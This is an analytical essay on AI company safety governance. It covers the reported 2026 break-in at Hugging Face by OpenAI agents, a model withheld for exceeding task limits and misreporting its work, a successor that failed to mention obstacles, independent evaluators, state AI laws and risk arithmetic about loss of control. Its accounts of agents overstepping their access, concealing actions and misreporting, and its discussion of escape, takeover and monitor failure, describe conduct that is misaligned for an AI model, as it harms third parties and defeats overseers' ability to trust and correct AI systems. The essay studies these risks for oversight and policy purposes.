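Testimony under oath would also help, because people may have raised doubts in conversations that nobody wrote down. A lawyer could ask the on-call staff what they thought would happen to them if they stopped an important test over a false alarm. If they expected trouble, they lacked real authority to stop tests, even if the rules allowed it.

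OpenAI's published account leaves most of this out. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the technical report for including almost none of the employees' reasoning. The board may have seen more, because its Safety and Security Committee oversaw the company's review.

METR has proposed deeper independent investigations that could take weeks or months. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the company's remedies address the cause. This would test the technical explanation well, but investigators would also need staff messages and budgets to learn whether managers sidelined anyone.

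A commenter on LessWrong wanted the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes, and suggested that legislators require it after serious incidents if companies do not offer it. For now, California's lawsuit is one of the most likely ways to get the records. If the case settles early, many of them may never become public.

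## Cases in which safety concerns prevailed

In September 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI dropped its planned release of a new model because the model had done badly in alignment tests. That decision would have been very unlikely if the company's safety staff had no influence. It is stronger evidence against the critics' account of how lost influence leads to catastrophe if OpenAI gave up a lot by making it and had no other reason to wait.

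### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. The company's researchers raised concerns during internal tests, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which drew on a Wall Street Journal report. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the limits of its task, and the other whether it reported what it had done.

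Researchers raised the concern and the head of safety defended the decision in public, but it is less clear who made the decision. Jain may only have given advice that the chief executive accepted, and the chief executive could reject the same advice next time.

A rule that OpenAI had introduced for the earlier GPT-6 Astra and similar models may have helped her. It set up "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", meaning that employees could not use a model until it had been through the tests. But that process governs use inside the company, and may not have determined whether a model was released to the public.

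OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers got their next upgrade about a month late. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new model took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file. OpenAI seems to have fixed the first of GPT-6.1's two weaknesses, but something like the second remained, at least without the extra instructions OpenAI added to Codex. Outsiders would need to see the pass mark to know whether OpenAI held both models to the same standard.

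Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra probably hurt OpenAI less than it might have at another time. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it had plenty of new products to sell. A model that goes beyond its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, and Allan Dafoe would expect competition to reward a company for fixing that. The case is good evidence that alignment tests can stop a launch, but weaker evidence that safety staff would win an argument over a danger customers never notice.

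### Four weeks for GPT-6 Astra

The earlier delay of GPT-6 Astra is a better test, because the main danger was to people other than OpenAI's customers. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The first organisations got access on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

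After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. It held back larger training runs for future versions until 28 August, when it had set new security requirements for them.

The Preparedness Framework required stronger safeguards for models at the Critical level, both during development and before release. The evidence that Astra had reached that level was unusually concrete. In a test conducted by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

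OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also built a test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56 percent of trials, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests itself. It credits part of the improvement to research that began long before August, so the delay does not explain all of it. The safeguards also had commercial drawbacks, because OpenAI warned customers that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work and limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

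The timing of OpenAI's pause does not fit well with the claim that companies cut safety when a rival is close. OpenAI announced a pause in some of its work days after Anthropic, its closest rival, had publicly insisted that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that by late September, both companies had reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety.

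Anthropic may have been matching OpenAI's restraint, as firms can in Fudenberg and Koh's models. But both companies had just discovered that their agents had broken into real systems, which gave each a reason to slow down whatever the other did. Both were also preparing to go public, and another break-in could have been very expensive. A four-week delay is also little evidence of whether either company would accept a six-month one.

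### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, before any of these incidents became public, Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to everyone, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected organisations, which could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. The public got a model of the same class about two months later, on 9 June, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

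Outsiders cannot tell who at Anthropic first asked for the restriction, or whether anyone opposed it. No obvious rule required it, because Anthropic's February policy promised delays for models that could greatly speed up AI progress, not for models skilled at hacking. Only weeks earlier, Anthropic had dropped its unconditional promise to pause, which shows that a company can weaken its formal commitments and still hold back a dangerous model. But staff who want the next model restricted will have to persuade their leaders again.

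Anthropic could also have had commercial reasons. Large models are expensive to run, and a small group of big organisations may be easier to serve than the public. Calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises its abilities. But the danger was at least partly real. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, although its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

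Before the June launch, outside testers had little evidence about the abilities of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic introduced alongside Fable 5. METR (2026) gave the model 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on what it could do, but it did too well for the tasks to provide one. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic. When their tests become too easy, outside testers depend more on what the company chooses to share.

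### What outside assessors may see and publish

Testing a finished model also comes too late for some dangers. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, and depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. The Hugging Face attack is a clear example, because most of the agents used a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

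Both companies have now given assessors internal access. In October, Anthropic gave a team from METR "employee-like access", as described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

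OpenAI followed in November with four assessors. Apollo Research is studying whether models secretly work against their developers. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, is examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training.

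| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected internal tests |
| What the company can remove from a report | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only internally |
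| What the assessor can reveal about removals | That they happened, and whether findings depended on the missing material | How they affect the conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. METR published an assessment of Anthropic's October work on 5 November, so any delay in that case was short.

That assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much a company can remove from a report even without a veto. METR studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but, to avoid helping other developers, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know METR's conclusions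 but have to trust its judgement of the evidence that was removed.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but disagreed with the company about its early warning threshold, which METR thought the models might already have crossed. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that METR's findings about faster AI research led to concern in the field, and that some people called for new regulation. An assessor without formal power can still influence a company this way if legislators and the public pay attention.

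OpenAI's assessors have less than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman pledged in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms as "not comparable" to that. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and can refuse requests for more access, although Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the arrangement because nobody had forced OpenAI to accept it, but said it failed to meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

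The restrictions on talking to staff are especially relevant to marginalisation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

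Employees on a list of approved contacts at least know that they may speak to assessors, which matters after OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, by his account over how he had communicated with METR. But a safety researcher whose manager had just rejected a warning might not be on the list, and might not want OpenAI to know about the conversation. Messages between that researcher and the manager would also be among the best evidence that the safety team had lost influence. Assessors who can examine models but not these messages could identify a dangerous model without learning that the safety team had been sidelined.

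### Who can act on a finding

None of the assessors has announced that it has the power to stop a release, or a right of refusal like the one in the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme. The closest equivalent at OpenAI is Transluce's right to take disputes to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also get the full, unredacted report. OpenAI says the committee can delay a major release, and the report could alert it to problems it would otherwise have missed.

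Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not yet used its right to request an outside review of the company's risk reports, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The article also reports that Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may already give significant help, but says they do not meet the new threshold. It may have made the change because it learned that the old threshold was a poor guide to danger, or because its models had reached it. An outside reviewer with access to the company's reasoning could help determine which.

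Even a veto over releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. An assessor would have needed to notice the danger in time and have the power to stop an internal test. Apollo's and METR's work on training and internal use could help assessors notice such dangers in time.

### What the law now requires

California law now imposes some of these safety duties. The Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. This addresses the first link in the chain, that safety is optional. But each company still writes its own framework, and can change it if it publishes the new version and explains why.

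In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public allegation of a breach. It accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for a model with High cyber ability. OpenAI replied that it had complied, arguing, as Fortune reported, that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if such a model could also work independently for long periods. The dispute was therefore about the meaning of a document that OpenAI had written and could rewrite more clearly, or more loosely. Only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty under the act, so a watchdog can draw attention to a breach but cannot take the company to court over it.

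California's whistleblower rules address the fourth link, in which safety staff lose authority or leave. They protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with the authority to address it. The company may not retaliate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and pass the reports on to their directors.

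The act would help an engineer who expected to be fired for writing to the attorney general, but it would help less in some of the disputes at OpenAI and Anthropic. It protects disclosures only to listed recipients, which do not include outside evaluators or other AI companies, so it would not clearly have covered Korbak's conversations with METR or Mikita Balesni's work with other companies. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic, may not have had the kind of job that qualifies for protection.

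New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), they must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. That is less than 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue. The act addresses the first link, and its reporting deadline could also weaken the fifth, because people would have less time to get used to a serious incident before outsiders learn of it.

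But staff must first recognise that an incident is serious. The OpenAI employees who noticed agents exchanging messages in May probably would not have classified this as a critical incident, since nobody seemed to have been harmed yet.

Illinois goes further on checking, with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits do not start until 2028. They mainly address the first link, but could expose the fifth if an auditor notices that a company has been treating breaches of its own rules as normal.

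California's act sets no minimum for safety spending, staff or testing time. The main duties in New York and Illinois concern publication, reporting and audits, so they don't guarantee a safety budget either. A company could meet all these duties while giving its testers one week with each model. The laws also only partly reduce competitive pressure. Publishing a framework no longer puts a company at a disadvantage to covered rivals, because they must publish one too, but testing for longer still can.

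### When a check becomes a formality

An outside check, whether compulsory or voluntary, can lose its effectiveness while continuing to exist, as certification did when Boeing's own employees carried out much of it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, has too many social ties to AI companies, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take back. An accountant with such close ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

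METR had disclosed those ties itself, and two months later it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold, which is some evidence that friendship has not silenced it. But both sides considered the models in question low-risk. Publishing a finding that could delay a launch would take more independence, especially if Anthropic could respond by ending METR's access.

Cotra raises another problem that would remain even if the assessors were completely independent. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to pass it. An auditor may therefore have little to check except whether the company followed its own procedure. Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence itself so that researchers can develop real standards, but Anthropic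 removed most of METR's best evidence.

A check may have become a formality if the company refuses access to the most important material, ignores findings without explaining why, or replaces an assessor after a critical report. It is also a bad sign if assessors never object, but this takes many launches to detect. If a serious assessor would object to one launch in ten, the chance of no objections is still 59 percent over five launches (0.9⁵) and 12 percent over twenty. Refused requests for access can signal a problem much sooner, so Transluce's promise to publish them may be one of the most useful terms in its agreement.

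## From recoverable failure to irreversible catastrophe

A check that has become a formality can let a failure through, but people can usually investigate the failure and repair the check. The last step in the critics' argument is that after an AI failure, people might not get that chance.

### Trial and error

David Robinson oversaw the safety reports on 12 of OpenAI's model launches and led the drafting of its Preparedness Framework, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. In an Atlantic essay explaining his resignation, he said OpenAI looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

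The first half of this is true almost by definition, since a company that fixes problems after they appear has to have the problems first. That method is sensible for improving a chatbot that gives bad recipes. Whether it is dangerous depends on whether the second half is also true. The attack on Hugging Face was certainly a more serious failure than a bad recipe, but a few incidents at one company cannot establish a trend.

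In 2025, OpenAI defended the method by saying it had come to see AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. In such a "continuous world", it argued, a company makes the next system safe by learning from the current one. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes the passage, in which OpenAI treats its decision to withhold GPT-2, an early language model, as disproportionately cautious. The example is fair, since few people would now call GPT-2 dangerous.

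Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, objected that this reasoning biased the company towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). That would shift the burden of proof from showing that a model is safe to showing that it is dangerous. But a company can learn in steps without this shift if it releases a model gradually and demands positive evidence of safety before each step.

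Robinson wants AI companies to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). He seems right about planning and backup systems, but aviation and nuclear power learned much of what they know from accidents, and nobody in those industries knows how to align an AI.

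OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Its pause after the Hugging Face attack is an example of the method Robinson criticises, because it came after the failure. GPT-6.1 Astra is a better counterexample, since tests revealed the problem before any customer had the model.

### What would make a failure irreversible

Any fatal accident is irreversible for the people it kills, but it becomes an irreversible catastrophe when society can neither restore what it had nor learn from what happened. After the 737 MAX crashes, investigators had wreckage and documents, regulators could ground every other aircraft of that type, and Boeing had time to change the design. After an AI failure, any of these could be missing.

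A company can switch off a model on its own computers, but not a stolen copy on someone else's. Thieves can also take the methods used to train it. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, argued on a podcast in November that companies protect these methods so poorly that they should not develop better ones for now. If they later slowed down for safety, an adversary with the stolen methods could race ahead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). So a theft that hurts nobody at the time could still remove the option of stopping later.

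Unlike a cracked seal, an AI might also resist repair. If it is pursuing a goal that people would want to change, it has a reason to conceal the goal, copy itself, or gain enough influence that nobody can switch it off. Some harms could be too large or happen too fast to recover from, such as an engineered disease that spread widely before doctors identified it.

Loss of control could also be gradual. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), a researcher who worked on a report on the subject describes a model that first withholds information, then misleads people, and then acts against their intentions, while appearing normal most of the time. She adds that people often dismiss such behaviour as "glitches". Safety staff have more chances to notice the problem when it develops gradually, although everyone also has more time to get used to it.

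### Christiano's warning

When he joined the board in September, Christiano explained why he fears an irreversible loss of control. He forecasts, though very uncertainly, that AI may do all the work of AI research within several months to several years. The automated researchers could then improve the methods that produce them. If this feedback is strong enough, algorithms could improve more in six months than they have in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented. He believes the result would be superintelligent AI.

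Companies train agents to maximize reward, which could lead an agent to seek power and hide what it has done. Christiano considers the recent incidents evidence that this danger is real. If companies build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently and says "most people could die".

The feedback is the least certain step, and he acknowledges that the evidence for it is weak. If scarce chips or slow experiments hold research back, companies would have much longer to find and correct their mistakes.

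Christiano put the risk at 4 percent over one year and 15 percent over three, and described these figures as subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model. On the November podcast, speaking as a private citizen, he said the risk over the next year looked more like 10 percent than 1 percent. This may be a smaller increase than it sounds, because 4 percent is already proportionally closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He also said the risk would be significantly above 10 percent if developers raced ahead without precautions.

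### How small risks add up

A small risk can become a substantial one if people take it many times. OpenAI told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. If each of 80 independent incidents had a 0.1 percent chance of being unrecoverable, the chance of at least one unrecoverable incident would be 1 − 0.999⁸⁰, or about 7.7 percent. The 0.1 percent is only illustrative, because nobody knows the right percentage for OpenAI's incidents, and for many of them it may have been practically zero.

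The result depends heavily on whether the risk changes from one incident to the next:

| Risk per incident, starting at 0.1% | Chance of catastrophe in 80 incidents | In 200 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 2% each time, as people learn | 3.9% | 4.8% |
| Stays the same | 7.7% | 18.1% |
| Rises by 2% each time, as AI becomes more capable | 17.6% | 92.6% |

If the risk per incident keeps falling at this rate, the total risk never goes above 4.9 percent, however many incidents follow. If it rises, most of the danger comes from later incidents, and the 200th alone has a 5.1 percent chance of being unrecoverable. OpenAI's defence of learning in steps depends on something like the first row, while Robinson fears the third. Eighty incidents would be far too few to tell which is right. Even if all 80 were recoverable, the risk per incident could plausibly have been as high as 3.7 percent, because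 at that level there would still be a 5 percent chance of recovering from every one.

Incidents can also share a cause. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that all of a company's models have the same hidden flaw. If they have it, each incident has a 10 percent chance of being unrecoverable, and otherwise the chance is zero. The average risk per incident is still 0.1 percent, but the chance of catastrophe over 80 incidents falls to about 1 percent, because catastrophe is possible only if the models have the flaw, in which case it is almost certain. If the flaw affects only more capable models, a long run of harmless incidents with weaker ones is no evidence that it is absent.

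The definition of an incident also matters. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. If 10,000 independent episodes each had a 0.1 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one would be about 1 in 22,000. Since no catastrophe has happened, the risk in a typical episode must be far lower. The number of recorded episodes can therefore rise without the danger increasing, especially when companies have just started to search for them.

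### The case for learning in steps

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to manage AI's risks much as they manage those of other technologies. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk. They also warn that drastic measures, taken because superintelligent AI might be hard to control, could make matters much worse.

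In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say they think the events of that summer support their position. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. Kapoor and Narayanan reject the idea that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic and prefer to build defences against specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

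The warnings brought a reaction. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both called for slower development (NPR, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI was also spending more than $500,000 a day to review its agents' past activity. That expense gives it a financial reason to prevent another incident. However, NASA also reacted quickly after it lost Challenger, and its safety staff still lacked independence when it lost Columbia.

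A catastrophe would usually require several defences to fail. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) groups research on AI safety into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them, and making society more resilient. If a dangerous AI had to get past four independent defences that each failed 10 percent of the time, all four would fail in 0.01 percent of cases.

This calculation is reassuring only if the defences are independent. If there were also a 1 percent chance that a single problem disabled all four, the chance of total failure would be about 1.01 percent, a hundred times higher. OpenAI's barriers in July could fail together in this way. A monitor built from the same model as the agents it watches could also share their faults.

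Kapoor and Narayanan admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. These concessions weaken the parts of the optimistic case that depend on what companies do, and bring it closer to the critics' account of neglected safety work.

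### Where the two sides disagree

Part of the disagreement is about how likely an outcome has to be before it should determine policy. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they were describing the median outcome and had not tried to estimate probabilities. Christiano's estimate of a 15 percent chance that people lose control over three years leaves an 85 percent chance that they keep it. Both sides could therefore be right about the most likely future and still disagree about how much to give up to avoid a less likely one.

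They also differ on speed. Nearly ten years of progress in six months would be roughly 18 times the old pace. OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its agents about eight weeks after a team first noticed the agents' message board. At Christiano's pace, those eight weeks would bring more than two and a half years of ordinary progress. Companies could also use AI to speed up their investigations, but they would then have to trust that AI.

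Another assumption is that dangerous behaviour will become visible early. The incidents of 2026 support this less than they seem to, because an agent that successfully hid its actions would not appear in the record. Robinson warns that models are getting better at recognising tests and might behave differently in real use. If so, good test results could become less informative as the stakes rise. However, to stay hidden, an agent would have to deceive many different monitors for a long time, and one lapse could expose it.

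The last major disagreement is over whether people can control an AI they have not aligned. Kapoor and Narayanan think extra money would do more good if spent on control (monitoring and restricting agents) than on alignment. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up with AI's abilities, given enough investment. Christiano expects control to fail once AI is superintelligent. No experiment on today's models can settle this, although repeated failures to contain weaker models would be evidence against Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism.

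### How much a strong safety team could change

Jacob Coxon, the former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, said in NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) that nobody yet knows how to control these systems safely, or whether researchers will find out in time. If that is true, a safety team with more staff and authority still could not make a superintelligent AI safe. Its value would depend on the situation:

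| Situation | What a strong safety team could change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| A known method works, but the company is not using it | It could make the company use the method | More capable models might defeat the method |
| No known method works, and tests reveal the danger | It could stop the training or the release | Other companies might continue |
| No known method works, but the tests look good | Very little, unless the company requires positive evidence of safety | The team might approve a dangerous model |

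The Hugging Face attack belongs mostly in the first row, since Kapoor and Narayanan believe that known control methods would have prevented it. Safety staff with enough influence could have kept the test contained and prevented the attack on another company. In the second row, a team that could only recommend extra safeguards would achieve little, because the only effective safeguard would be to stop. A team with a veto could stop its own company, but in Gan's model that achieves far less than a rule that binds every company.

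Christiano thinks reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take national and international coordination. But he thinks developers can do a lot on their own by slowing down, improving their safeguards and publishing evidence about the risks. A strong safety team could help with all of this, and its evidence might persuade governments to restrain other companies too.

Some of the work has to start early. Christiano estimates that fixing the security problem would take months at least, and possibly six to 12. A company that neglected security now might have no incident for a year, then find it could not safely pause because others already had its methods.

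The value of a pause also depends on what people do with it. If researchers had a 3 percent chance each month of finding a reliable way to control a superintelligent AI, a year's delay would give them about a 31 percent chance of success. If the monthly chance were 0.3 percent, a year would give them only about a 3.5 percent chance, and the main benefit of the delay would be more time for governments to agree on limits.
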